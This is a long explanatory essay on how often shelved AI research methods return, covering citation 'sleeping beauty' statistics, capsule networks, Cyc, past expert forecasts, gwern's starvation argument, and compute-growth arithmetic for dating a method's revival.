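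Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks read cheques in the 1990s, left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs to work on world models. A world model predicts what will happen next, including what would follow from a particular action, so that a machine can try out a plan before acting on it. LeCun's design, JEPA, does not predict every pixel of the next image. An encoder E first compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, and a predictor P works on those lists. In simplified form, training reduces

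error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is the present image, a is an action and y is the image that follows. This lets the program ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. The difficulty is that E could achieve a perfect score by turning every image into the same numbers, so the training procedure has to prevent that.

The published results are modest so far. A robot using V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former group at Meta built, moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. Transformer reports that planning with such models still works only for fairly short and specific tasks. Other kinds of world model already generate realistic images and help to train self-driving cars. The start-ups also face competition from Google DeepMind, which announced in early 2025 that it would build very large world models.

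Companies that bet on reinforcement learning want a machine to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. The basic method, temporal difference learning, dates from the 1980s, when Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described it mathematically. The program keeps an estimate V(s) of how much future reward to expect from each situation s. After acting, it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′ and corrects the estimate:

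V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The part in brackets measures how much better things turned out than the program expected, and neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system carries a similar signal. Pure trial and error can take a huge number of trials, so many of these researchers also want a world model.

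Reinforcement learning has never been dormant the way neural networks were, and companies already use it to train language models on tasks with checkable answers. The new bet is that it can work without first training a model to imitate human text. Neurosymbolic work has stronger results, but only in mathematics, where AlphaProof and Aristotle have produced proofs.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, has said that an age of scaling ended in 2025 and that the field is back to an "age of research", this time with big computers. Transformer finds little hard evidence for a limit to scaling. Language models have kept improving as companies made them larger, and they now complete many long tasks without supervision. The case against language models rests mostly on the intuition that such a crude method cannot reach AGI. They might reach it before any alternative is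 ready. If world models or a new way of learning turn out to help, the companies with the largest language models can add them, as Moonshot and Alibaba did with recurrent layers.

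## How often shelved methods return

Neural networks revived after most of the field had given up on them twice. That is encouraging for the researchers who left large companies to look for alternatives to language models, but how encouraging depends on how many other methods the field gave up on for good, and nobody has counted them. The closest measurements are of how often neglected papers and abandoned software revive. These rates differ several-hundredfold, mostly because the definitions of neglect and revival differ.

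### Sleeping beauties

People who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other researchers ignore it for years and then cite it heavily. The later paper that draws attention to it is called its "prince". Eugene Garfield, who created the first large citation index for science, wrote about such "delayed recognition" in 1980, and Anthony van Raan of Leiden University introduced the term "sleeping beauty" in 2004. Garfield's article was itself a mild case. *Forsaking your own* (2025) dates its awakening to 2006 or 2007 and names van Raan's paper as its prince. Of the 187 citations Garfield's article received after van Raan's paper appeared, 141 came from papers that also cited van Raan.

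Early studies had to choose a minimum number of years of neglect and a minimum number of later citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided both choices with a "beauty coefficient", B. Picture a graph of a paper's citations per year, with a straight line from its year of publication to its best year. For each year up to the best one, take the amount by which the actual citations fall short of the line and divide it by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum of the results:

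B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), for t from 0 to t_m

ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_m − c_0) · t / t_m

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication, t_m is the year with the most citations, c_m is the number of citations in that year, and ℓ_t is the height of the line in year t.

Suppose a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 9 and ten in year 10, its best year. The line rises by one citation a year, so the shortfall grows from 0 in year 0 to 9 in year 9, then drops to 0 in year 10. B is therefore 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 + 0 = 45. If the ten citations had come in year 20 instead, after twenty years with none, B would be 95. In the first example, two citations a year from year 1 to year 9 would have cut B from 45 to 13.5, because early citations reduce each year's shortfall and increase the number it is divided by.

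Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers published between 1900 and 2011 and listed in the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. The values range continuously over several orders of magnitude, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so any count of sleeping beauties depends on the cutoff chosen. The top 1% begins at a B of about 33, which would include the invented paper above, even though ten citations in a year is not many.

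Chance does not explain the high scores. When the group shuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping each paper's total the same, no paper scored above 30, whereas one physics paper scored 1,722 with its real citations.

Many papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. The statistician Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way to summarise many measurements with a few combinations of them, has a B of 3,978 and an awakening date of 2002. The new interest often came from other fields. About 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest B got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. For example, a 1977 study of a small social network attracted little notice for about 30 years, until network scientists began using its data to test programs that find communities.

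However, 11 of the 15 papers with the highest B have awakening dates between 1997 and 2007, although their publication dates range from 1901 to 1958. By the late 1990s, researchers were publishing more papers and could search old ones online, so some of these awakenings probably reflect changes in how people find and cite papers. Ke and colleagues warn against comparing B across fields or periods.

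### The odds for a neglected paper

Van Raan (2004) found that the chance of awakening after a deep sleep falls as a power law with the length of the sleep, so each doubling of the sleep divides the chance by the same factor. The counts in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) show how steep the fall is. He searched papers published since 1980 for sleeping beauties, using 72 combinations of thresholds, and found between 0 and 3,994 in physics, depending on the combination. In the table below, a paper counts as awakened if it averages at least five citations a year in the two years after its sleep.

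| Average citations a year during the sleep | Physics papers that awakened after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 of 989,205 (1 in 19,000) | 3 of 555,276 (1 in 185,000) |
| At most one | 3,994 of 2,409,619 (1 in 600) | 871 of 1,817,650 (1 in 2,100) |

Papers with no citations were about ten times less likely to awaken if they had slept twice as long, but in the larger group they were about three and a half times less likely. This fits van Raan's earlier finding that the length of the sleep matters less when the sleep is lighter, though the tenfold figure is based on just three papers.

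In his main analysis, van Raan counted papers that received at most one citation a year for ten years, then at least five a year for the next ten. He found 389 in physics (about one in 2,700 of the papers that met the first condition), 265 in chemistry (one in 4,400) and 367 in engineering and computer science (one in 3,100). These are the closest published figures to a base rate, but it would be a mistake to apply them to AI research paths, because most of the million or so neglected papers in each field probably didn't propose a research path.

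More than half of these sleeping beauties were application-oriented, which van Raan takes as a sign that they might be delayed innovations. The share is 53% in physics, about 70% in chemistry, and 100% in engineering and computer science, because he counts all work in those last two fields as applied. He classifies papers mainly by journal, so an application-oriented paper did not necessarily lead to anyone building something.

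Patents are better evidence of use. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, van Raan (2016) reports that patents cite 16% of sleeping beauties in physics, 23% in chemistry and 29% in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of all papers. The comparison is a little unfair because sleeping beauties by definition end up with many citations, and most papers never do. Deep neglect makes an awakening less likely, but how deeply a paper had slept did not predict its later scientific or technological impact.

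### What citations leave out

Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether its method works. For example, statisticians used principal component analysis for decades after Harold Hotelling worked it out again in 1933, while hardly anyone cited Pearson's earlier paper on the method.

Tracking individual papers can also miss what happens to a research programme. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in a memorandum, so a database of journal articles could not have recorded its neglect, and a different group later revived the approach. *The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026) comes closer to tracking research programmes because it follows whole subjects. It can show mathematical logic declining and later reviving, partly through fuzzy logic and computer science. But it still counts publications, and people can publish a lot about a method that never works.

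The record of failures is also incomplete because it omits papers that were never cited. Ke's group analysed only papers with at least one citation, which left out about 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in the database. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) uses the same restriction, which makes sense for studying the shape of a citation history.

*Beyond the Grave* (2026) started with 12,570 abandoned scientific software projects and found that someone had later changed the code in 2,984 of them, or 24%. That is over 600 times van Raan's rate for physics papers, mainly because the study counted a project as abandoned after six months without activity. Many of the programmers had probably just been busy with something else.

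### Capsule networks

Failed AI methods are more informative than citation counts, because one can ask what each method lacked and whether faster computers later supplied it. Capsule networks are the most recent well-known case. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues proposed them in 2011, and he published the best-known version with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst in 2017. Capsule networks were meant to recognise an object from any viewpoint by using its parts and their arrangement.

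An ordinary unit in a neural network outputs one number, but a capsule outputs a list of numbers, u, treated as an arrow. The arrow's length gives the probability that a part, such as an eye, is present, and its direction describes the part's position, size and angle. Each capsule i predicts the output of each capsule j in the next layer by multiplying u_i by a table of weights, W_ij. The next layer combines these predictions:

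v_j = squash(Σ c_ij · W_ij · u_i), summed over i

The squash function keeps the arrow's length below 1. The number c_ij sets how much capsule i contributes to capsule j, and the program recalculates it for every image. The program compares each prediction with v_j, raises c_ij where they agree, and repeats. If the eye and mouth capsules both predict a face in the same place, their links to the face capsule grow stronger.

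Capsule networks matched the best results on handwritten digits with fewer parameters, and coped better with distorted images. They did not work on large collections of photographs. Hooker's evidence that modern chips handicap them came from *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019), which describes a problem the two researchers had run into in their own work. Software for GPUs is fast only on a small set of hand-tuned calculations, and the capsule calculation was not among them. The best workaround was to build it from the supported ones, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

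Capsule networks would probably have failed to scale even without this handicap. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 versions and found no sign that the networks learned how parts form wholes. One design had 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, but vanishing gradients left only about six in the fourth layer active after training. Capsules in the two middle layers sent their output to nearly the same destinations whatever the image showed. The best capsule design, from 2019, got 60% of ImageNet images right on its first guess, compared with about 90% for the best transformers and convolutional networks of 2021 and 2022. Mitterreiter and colleagues also cite work by others in which deeper capsule networks were no more accurate.

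More compute has not helped capsule networks so far. Even if the extra copying made training a hundred times slower, growth in the largest training runs would make up for that in about three years, so a company that believed in capsules could have paid for a proper test. Cheaper compute did help the competing convolutional networks. Air Street Press' *who remembers capsule networks*, an investor's blog post, points out that they got around many of their weaknesses with bigger datasets and altered copies of images, which left little reason to switch to capsules.

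None of this refutes the idea behind capsules, because Mitterreiter and colleagues tested only one way of implementing it. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) notes that capsule networks still led on small tests with unfamiliar viewpoints. *SynDaCaTE* (2025) says they have "largely been forgotten", but offers a dataset for testing whether a network learns parts and wholes. *Modern GLOM* (2026) takes up a successor to capsules that Hinton proposed in 2021. The second decline of neural networks lasted about twenty years, so by that standard it is too early to call capsules a permanent failure.

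### The Fifth Generation project and Cyc

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers for logic programming. In a logic program, people write facts and rules, and the computer searches for a chain of rules that answers a question. The ministry hoped for machines that could converse, translate and give expert advice. The project built working parallel computers but came nowhere near those goals, and few people outside the project used the machines. Hooker lists them among the computers of the period that favoured logic programming and suited neural networks badly.

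The planners were right that AI would need many processors working at once, but they expected those processors to run logical search, and the computers that now converse and translate use neural networks instead. Faster hardware alone could not have rescued logical search, because the number of possibilities to check grows exponentially, as it does in proof search. Theorem provers needed neural networks to guide them, which suggests that logic programming was held back more by the lack of such a guide than by a lack of compute.

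Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, tried to give computers common sense by having people write it down as logical statements. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* gives a classic example of why programs seemed to need it. "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" look alike, but "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second. To see this, a reader must know that fruit flies exist and "time flies" do not. Lenat's staff entered millions of statements over four decades. He hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, but it never did.

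By 1984, IBM's speech-recognition group had a statistical program that could transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech using the same basic approach. IBM's method already worked but was slow, so it mostly needed cheaper compute. Cyc, by contrast, needed people to write statements, and faster computers don't speed up that work, though language models might. Shortly before Lenat died in 2023, he and Gary Marcus proposed combining language models with Cyc, but nothing competitive has come of it yet.

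The three failures look like this beside four of the successes:

| Path | What it lacked | Has more compute helped? | Has it returned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks for images | Suitable chips, labelled images, training fixes | Yes, a great deal | Yes |
| Statistical translation | Fast computers, machine-readable text, an algorithm | Yes | Yes, until neural networks replaced it |
| Recurrent networks | Parallel training, a larger memory | Not without a new design | Yes, mainly as layers in hybrids |
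| Evolution strategies for language models | A pretrained model to start from | Indirectly, by making pretraining possible | Yes, for fine-tuning |
| Capsule networks | A way to learn parts and wholes | No | No |
| Fifth Generation logic machines | Guidance for the search | Only together with neural networks | No, though theorem proving has |
| Cyc | A source of knowledge other than hand-written statements | No | No |

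### Why the successes are easier to remember

Four of these seven paths returned, but that 57% does not estimate how often shelved methods return, because the paths were chosen for having succeeded or for being famous failures. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members that passed some selection. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied damage to aircraft in the Second World War. The returning bombers showed where a plane could be hit and still fly, but planes hit in more vulnerable places were missing from the sample.

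The size of the error depends on how much likelier people are to remember a return than a failure:

apparent odds of return = true odds × (chance of remembering a return / chance of remembering a failure)

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 dormant paths return, and that histories of the field mention 18 of those 20 but only 20 of the 980 failures. A reader of the histories would see 18 returns among 38 paths and conclude that 47% come back, when the true figure is 2%. Correcting this error requires knowing how much more likely histories are to mention a path that returned than one that didn't, and nobody knows that for AI.

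The same bias distorts explanations of why methods return. A trait that the successes share is not enough to explain their return unless we also know how many of the failures share it. For example, even if nearly every method that returned had first gained access to much more compute, that would not show that compute was the cause, because failures such as Cyc and capsule networks also gained access to cheaper compute.

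Published papers contain only the ideas that survived to publication. Dahl (2026) makes this point about a study that compared research ideas from language models with those in published papers. Ideas of a kind that rarely gets published will be rare in the papers even if researchers have them often. Some approaches to AI were presumably abandoned before anyone published a paper on them, so even a complete survey of the literature would miss them.

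### A dataset that would give a rate

A usable dataset would have to draw its list of paths from records made before anyone knew how they turned out. Medical researchers create such records by registering clinical trials in advance. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes to use 200 to 500 registered trials to test whether language models overestimate success, showing the models only what people knew when each trial began. AI has no such register, but historians could reconstruct one from the conference programmes, grant records and textbooks of, say, 1985, 1995 and 2005. They would need more than the textbooks, because Communications of the ACM reports that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, and a list based on those books would have left out the most important return in the field's history.

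For each path, the dataset would record when most researchers stopped working on it, what they said at the time that it lacked, and whether it or a recognisable descendant later became competitive. Some cases would be hard to judge. For example, companies stopped buying "expert systems", programs that apply rules written by specialists, after the 1980s, but they kept using much the same idea under the name "business logic". One person could call expert systems a failure and another could say they were never dormant, so whoever compiles the dataset would have to set the rules for classifying cases before counting them.

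Paths still dormant should count as "not yet returned", since a dataset that closed in 2005 would have recorded neural networks as a failure. This would give a chance of return for each year of dormancy, much like van Raan's figures for papers.

Even a count of shelved paths and returns would give an imprecise rate. If 10 out of 200 paths had returned, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. If the paths were split evenly among the five kinds of binding constraint, each group would have 40. Two returns in a group would also give an estimate of 5%, but the interval would be about 1% to 17%. AI may not even have had 200 distinct paths.

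## Forecasting whether and when a method will return

A base rate describes shelved methods in general, but anyone deciding whether to fund one also wants to know whether and when that particular method will work. Specialists have made such forecasts before, and some were clear enough to check later.

### What specialists predicted

The case against neural networks in 1969 was partly a forecast about scale. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) wrote that the machines of the day handled very simple problems well but got much worse as tasks became harder, and that making them bigger or running them longer didn't usually help much. They based this on their own theorems and the disappointing results of perhaps a hundred research groups.

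One theorem shows that a machine cannot always tell whether a drawing is all in one piece if it relies on a weighted sum of signals from detectors that each cover only a small patch. Suppose a long drawing is in two pieces, and a change at either end would join them, but making both changes would leave two pieces again. Each change alone must raise the weighted sum above the machine's threshold. No detector covers both ends, so the two changes together raise the sum further, and the machine wrongly reports one piece. Adding more detectors of the same kind doesn't help. A single unit cannot compute "exclusive or" for the same reason.

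The theorem still holds, but only for machines of that design. In 1988, when neural networks were back in fashion, the two men published an expanded edition of the book. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) called the story of powerful new network mechanisms "seriously exaggerated". His example was a network that had learned the exclusive-or function after 2,232 training cycles. He wrote that believers could be impressed that it learned at all, and sceptics by how slowly it learned. He expected none of the rival approaches to win outright, and thought researchers would stop looking for one mechanism behind all intelligence.

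How good Papert's judgment looks depends on when one checks. Bottou (2017) recalls in his *Foreword* to the book's reissue that neural-network research died again and reappeared two decades later as deep learning. A reader in 2000 would have agreed with Papert about the exaggeration, but by 2012 that was no longer so. His doubts about a universal mechanism look even weaker, since transformers now lead in most of AI. Because he gave no dates, he was not clearly wrong at any particular time.

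Supporters of neural networks have misjudged them too. A year after AlexNet, Bengio (2013) suggested in *Deep Learning of Representations* that the computation needed to train larger networks was "likely to scale much worse than linearly". He and Yann Dauphin had counted how many training errors each extra unit removed in a fixed number of training steps. The count fell as networks grew, eventually below the one error that a unit could remove by memorising a single misclassified example.

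Training did become far more expensive, but for a different reason. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger should train on ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times the compute. Each parameter still requires about six operations per token, regardless of model size. The growing inefficiency that Bengio feared did not stop researchers from building larger models. He also wrote that larger models systematically worked better and that AI would need much larger ones. One of his proposed remedies, to run only part of the network for each example, resembles today's mixture-of-experts models.

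In October 2023, the statistician David Donoho wrote in *Data Science at the Singularity* that brute-force scaling was unlikely to succeed over the next decade as it had over the last one, because the cost of training could not rise another hundredfold or thousandfold. At Epoch AI's rate of 3.5-fold a year, that cost has risen about 43-fold in the three years since, and would pass a hundredfold in mid-2027. His forecast has seven years left, but the reason he gave for it is close to being proved wrong. He also expected open research to narrow the gap with the big companies, and Kimi K3's results give some support to that.

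His other argument was that models improve terribly slowly with scale, following a power law with an exponent near zero. That describes the curves fairly, but he may have underrated how much a small drop in loss can be worth. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer gwern compares a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" with one that always gets the pronoun right. Any reader would notice the difference, but it changes the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this view, the last small improvements in prediction require most of what people call understanding, so a model's abilities can improve a lot even when its loss barely falls.

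Optimists have a poor record as well. In 2011 the OpenCog project, which combined a vision network, an evolutionary program-writer and a store of symbolic knowledge, planned to reach human-level AI in 2019–2021, but did not. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, though right about scaling, said GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race between companies. It credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with a better forecast. Decades ago he extended the trend in computing and concluded that hardware for insect-level systems would arrive in the 2010s, and hardware for the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s. His forecast was only about hardware, however, and "insect-level" is imprecise. Gwern knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction of what GPT-3 would be able to do.

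These are well-known cases, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. The sceptics had mostly found real obstacles, but they misjudged how long the obstacles would last or how much people would spend to get past them.

### The starvation argument

There may be a reason why experts underrate some methods in particular. gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his 2019 newsletter, argues that general methods fall into a trap:

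1. A general method has little knowledge built in, so it needs a lot of data and compute before it does anything well. While both are scarce, researchers get better results by building in what they already know.
2. The methods that gain most from built-in knowledge may also be the ones that scale worst, but nobody can see this, because nobody can afford a large test.
3. The general method keeps losing, so it gets little money and few people. That keeps it bad.
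4. After years of poor results, its supporters' appeals to future computers sound like wishful thinking, even as the necessary experiments get cheaper.
5. Eventually an experiment costs so little that a few enthusiasts can fail as often as they need to. Somebody finds a version that works, and the method seems to arrive from nowhere.

Gwern thinks that researchers with the right techniques could have produced impressive demonstrations on supercomputers years before 2012. But finding those techniques took many failed attempts, and nobody would pay for failures on a supercomputer. He therefore doubts that any single discovery could have brought deep learning forward by decades. He thinks backpropagation would have made little difference in the 1950s because there was so little computing power to run it on. In an interview quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Ilya Sutskever said that the ideas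 were there, but the field lacked labelled data, compute and then the conviction that combining them would work.

The newsletter *2019 News* claims that scaling had by then worked well beyond the sizes at which critics expected more elegant methods to be needed.

Much of this fits the history of neural networks. Some of the few people still working on them trained AlexNet on two gaming cards. Other parts fit less well. Banks used LeCun's networks in the 1990s, so the method had a respectable record on at least one task. Gwern also says that large datasets arrive after successful prototypes justify them, but Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet against advice, before the networks had succeeded.

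The argument would excuse any failing programme. Supporters of Cyc or capsule networks could also say that their method looks bad only because it is general, early and short of money. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 shelved methods will eventually return, and that early tests go badly for 45 of those 50 and for all the other 950. A method that has done badly then has a 4.5% chance of returning, compared with 5% before anyone tested it. If gwern is right, early failure is still evidence against a method, though weak evidence.

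To support a particular method, the argument needs evidence that failed methods lack, such as a curve that falls faster with compute than a rival method's. Gwern acknowledges this gap when he asks which graph he should have believed in the 1990s, and he can't remember seeing any graph of neural networks' performance over time.

General methods are not always better at large scale. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist quoted in notes by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, describes simulations of quantum fields where ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless, but where a network works once the symmetries of the physics are built into it. Learning those symmetries from data might require exponentially more data. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the preference for general methods applies more in subjects people know little about.

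Donoho would reject the argument because he thinks methods win through investment. Companies spent billions on deep learning, and he expects that other methods would have improved in much the same way with the same money. He cites later work in which a more mathematically transparent design matched AlexNet's gain. If he is right, dormancy tells us little about a method's quality, and a backer with enough money could revive many dormant methods. The LSTM is some evidence against him, since it improved more slowly with compute than the transformer even though many talented people worked on it. Money can fix bad settings and slow code, but it may not change how quickly a method improves with compute.

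### Working out a date

For a method that lacks compute, a rough date takes five steps.

1. Name the binding constraint. If it is an idea or a measurement nobody can make, the rest of the calculation does not apply.
2. Estimate the gap, which is the compute the method needs divided by the compute available now.
3. Choose a growth rate that reflects what people will actually spend on this method.
4. Decide which algorithmic gains carry over to it.
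5. Repeat the calculation with less favourable assumptions and give the results as a range.

The arithmetic is

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth)

Training Grok 4 took 5×10^26 FLOP. Kokotajlo's thought experiment uses 10^35 FLOP, which is 200 million times as much, and Cotra's estimate for repeating evolution is 10^41. If training compute grows fivefold a year, going from Grok 4's level to 10^35 FLOP would take log(2×10^8)/log(5), or about 12 years. Reaching 10^41 would take about 20.

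If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the same money goes 15 times further each year and the waits shrink to 7 and 12 years. But researchers measured that threefold rate on language models, where many of the gains came from better text or adjustments to the transformer. Neither would help simulate an ocean full of worms. Over 12 years, a threefold rate compounds to more than 500,000-fold, which is a lot to assume for a method that hardly anyone is working on.

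The answers also depend heavily on how fast compute grows.

| Yearly growth in compute | Years to 10^35 | Years to 10^41 | Years to 10^35 with threefold algorithmic progress | Years to 10^41 with threefold algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 12 | 20 | 7 | 12 |
| 3-fold | 17 | 30 | 9 | 15 |
| 2-fold | 28 | 48 | 11 | 18 |
| 1.49-fold (cheaper chips only) | 48 | 83 | 13 | 22 |

Without algorithmic progress, the trend in the top row cannot continue long enough for its forecast to be right. Training Grok 4 would take roughly 350 million hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed, or $700 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a run 12 years later would cost about $2,000 trillion, more than fifteen times the world's annual output.

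A better forecast puts a ceiling on spending. Suppose that a run can cost at most $1 trillion, and that this limit rises 2% a year with the economy. Costs reach the limit after about six years, when the largest run is near 6×10^30 FLOP. After that, compute grows only about 1.5-fold a year. The forecast is then roughly 8 to 29 years from now for 10^35 FLOP and 17 to 62 years for 10^41. The longer times assume no algorithmic gains, while the shorter ones assume that the threefold gains carry over in full and never slow down.

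Even these ranges apply only if somebody spends the largest budget in the world on the method. They also estimate only when enough compute will be available, and a method can still fail with enough compute.

Minsky's estimate shows how long a method can take to succeed after enough compute becomes available. His 1951 machine had 40 neurons, and he later thought a useful one might need as many as a million, 25,000 times more. If computation rises in proportion to the number of neurons, and compute doubles every 20 months as it did before 2010, the machine becomes possible around 1975. If every neuron connects to every other, computation rises with the square of their number and the date moves to about 2000. AlexNet had 650,000 neurons, close to Minsky's guess, but it did not arrive until 2012 because people also had to find a training method that worked in deep networks and collect a million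 labelled photographs. The calculation is best read as giving a date before which success is unlikely, unless better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

Brain emulation is constrained by the recording of living neurons, so forecasts such as Schons's have to follow progress in microscopes and tissue handling instead of chips. If a method is held back by a missing idea, there is no trend to extrapolate.

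### Fast growth and the years after it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a similar calculation to revise his view of when AGI would arrive. He had been suspicious of placing so much of the probability in this decade, because that seemed to treat the people alive now as special. He came to think that the uncertainty is about how many orders of magnitude more compute AGI needs, and that time matters only because of how quickly people scale up compute. Koene (2024) reprints his account in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*.

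Suppose AGI needs between zero and ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, which includes algorithmic gains, and every amount in that range is equally likely. Aschenbrenner expected about five orders of magnitude in four years, which would give a 12.5% chance of AGI in each of those years. If growth then slowed to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the chance would drop to 2.5% a year, and the remaining 50% would be spread over two decades. The assumptions other than his growth rate are invented, but the example shows why the most likely single year can be early even for someone who is very unsure.

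He gives three reasons to expect the slowdown. Computing clusters costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion are near the limit of what companies can afford. Chip makers can switch from general-purpose to specialised designs, and from high-precision to low-precision numbers, only once. Algorithmic progress should also slow once most talented people already work on AI, though he calls this the hardest part to predict. His growth rate is close to the 15-fold a year used above, or 4.7 orders of magnitude in four years.

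The argument applies only to dormant paths that lack compute and can attract a share of the new spending. Where a path is missing an idea, capable researchers might find it in any year they look for it. The slowdown could help neglected methods, because a group on a fixed budget stops falling further behind the largest runs in compute once spending on those runs levels off.

Koene, a neuroscientist who has long promoted brain emulation, accepts Aschenbrenner's reasoning and asks what happens if AGI does not arrive in time. He argues that scaling beyond a trillion dollars would make little economic sense compared with hiring people. Progress would then depend on new insights, which might well have to come from the brain. He therefore thinks anyone who wants to hedge should start on whole-brain emulation now. He prefers it to ordinary neuroscience because he thinks the brain's abilities come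 from several different algorithms working together, and studying one region in isolation would miss how they do so. Detailed scans would also let researchers follow a single thought through its circuit.

Koene has a reason to hedge against scaling running out, and the case for starting early is sound. Schons puts even a mouse emulation in the 2030s, and a project that began after scaling had visibly failed would lose a decade. The choice of brain emulation as the hedge is less convincing, because the missing insight could come as easily from mathematics or a neglected paper on learning algorithms as from the brain.

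### Early signs

Papert's sceptic and believer interpreted the same network and the same 2,232 repetitions differently. A single result at one network size usually allows both readings. The slope of performance against compute is more useful, though its usefulness depends on the range of compute over which people measure it.

In the invented example of methods A and B, B starts 32% behind at 10^16 FLOP and overtakes A near 10^20. Suppose each comparison of their losses could be off by 2%. If the tests cover only a tenfold range of compute, the difference between the exponents could be from 0.013 to 0.047, which puts the crossover between 4×10^18 and 5×10^25 FLOP. Tests over a thousandfold range narrow that to between about 3×10^19 and 10^21. The results of the narrower tests would still look respectable on a graph, but the forecast from them is nearly useless for planning, while a forecaster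 could work with the one from the wider tests.

A wide range of sizes helps only if people tune both methods properly at every size, as the disputes over LSTMs and Chen's transformer variants showed. The evidence is most persuasive when a group fits the curve to small runs, publishes the loss it expects from a much larger run, and only then carries out that run.

Efficient software is easier to observe but harder to interpret as a sign that a method will return. Moonshot contributed code to vLLM for running hybrids, which let other companies use recurrent layers without solving the same problem again and partly addressed one of MiniMax's complaints. But good software is often a late sign, because it means somebody with money has already decided the method is worth the effort. It also speeds up each operation without changing the scaling exponent, so it can rescue a method that was too slow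 to compete but not one that was failing to learn.

When a new component appears, it is probably the best sign that a method will return, because people can try it immediately. Once language models could write code, anyone evolving programs could replace random edits with them and see whether results improved. As these models got better at writing code, there was good reason to expect later systems to need fewer samples, as they did.

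The same reasoning suggests looking next at methods that failed because they lacked something a language model can now supply. Even these methods may not return, since Cyc has not, although language models can write millions of common-sense statements.

### Retrying old ideas with AI agents

In gwern's account, researchers can escape the trap once a failed attempt no longer takes much time or money. AI agents, programs that use a language model to write code, run it and react to the results, could reduce both further by doing work that used to take a graduate student months.

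Barnett's figures suggest that many tests need little hardware. All the experiments in the original transformer paper would take about 28 hours of H100 time, or $56 at $2 an hour. If a typical neglected idea needed no more than that, testing a thousand would cost at most $56,000, and the main expense would be paying people to write and debug the programs. There are signs in 2026 that AI can do part of that work. Case and Danger used Claude to help with the code and research for AlexNot, a kind of program that most of the field had abandoned. *KernelFoundry* automates the tuning of GPU programs, work that used to be a reason to avoid unusual methods.

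These examples cover parts of the job. In AlexNot, the researchers chose the question and judged the answer themselves, and a system that tunes kernels can be scored by speed. It is harder to score a judgment about whether an old method failed because of the idea itself or a poor setting.

The conflicting replications of evolution strategies in 2026 show how easily such judgements go wrong. If competent people disagree this much about one method, agents testing 1,000 methods would produce many contradictory results. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are good, the tests detect 80% of those, and 5% of the bad ones pass by chance. The agents would then report 65 successes, 49 of them false.

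Someone would have to test the 65 at a larger scale, where cheap labour helps less. Training the 7-billion-parameter hybrid of Merrill and colleagues on 6 trillion tokens took about 2.5×10^23 FLOP, or roughly $350,000 at the same price. The methods that matter most to the starvation argument are those that lose small tests. A thousand agents on small machines would all reject method B unless someone told them to compare slopes. MiniMax's hybrids had the opposite problem, matching full attention in small tests but falling behind in large ones.

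So agents should help most with ideas that people dropped because programming or tuning them was tedious. They can do much less for methods that work only at large scale. This could change if agents learn to choose their own experiments well, though Byrnes doubts that language models will.

### Does general AI need a new paradigm?

The people best placed to answer disagree, and several have a financial or professional stake in the answer. Aschenbrenner's most likely date for AGI is around the end of this decade. His forecast leaves room for a new paradigm, although he is often read as saying that scale will be enough, because the algorithmic progress he counts on runs "from tiny efficiencies to new paradigms". The strong scaling hypothesis, as gwern states it, does not require a new paradigm, because once researchers have a design that scales, larger versions of it should develop the remaining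 abilities by themselves. In 2020 he contrasted this with DeepMind's apparent belief that AGI would require finding the right algorithms piece by piece.

LeCun, Sutskever and Byrnes take the other side. Byrnes goes furthest, since he expects language models never to reach superintelligence. Koene thinks new insights become necessary only if scaling fails first.

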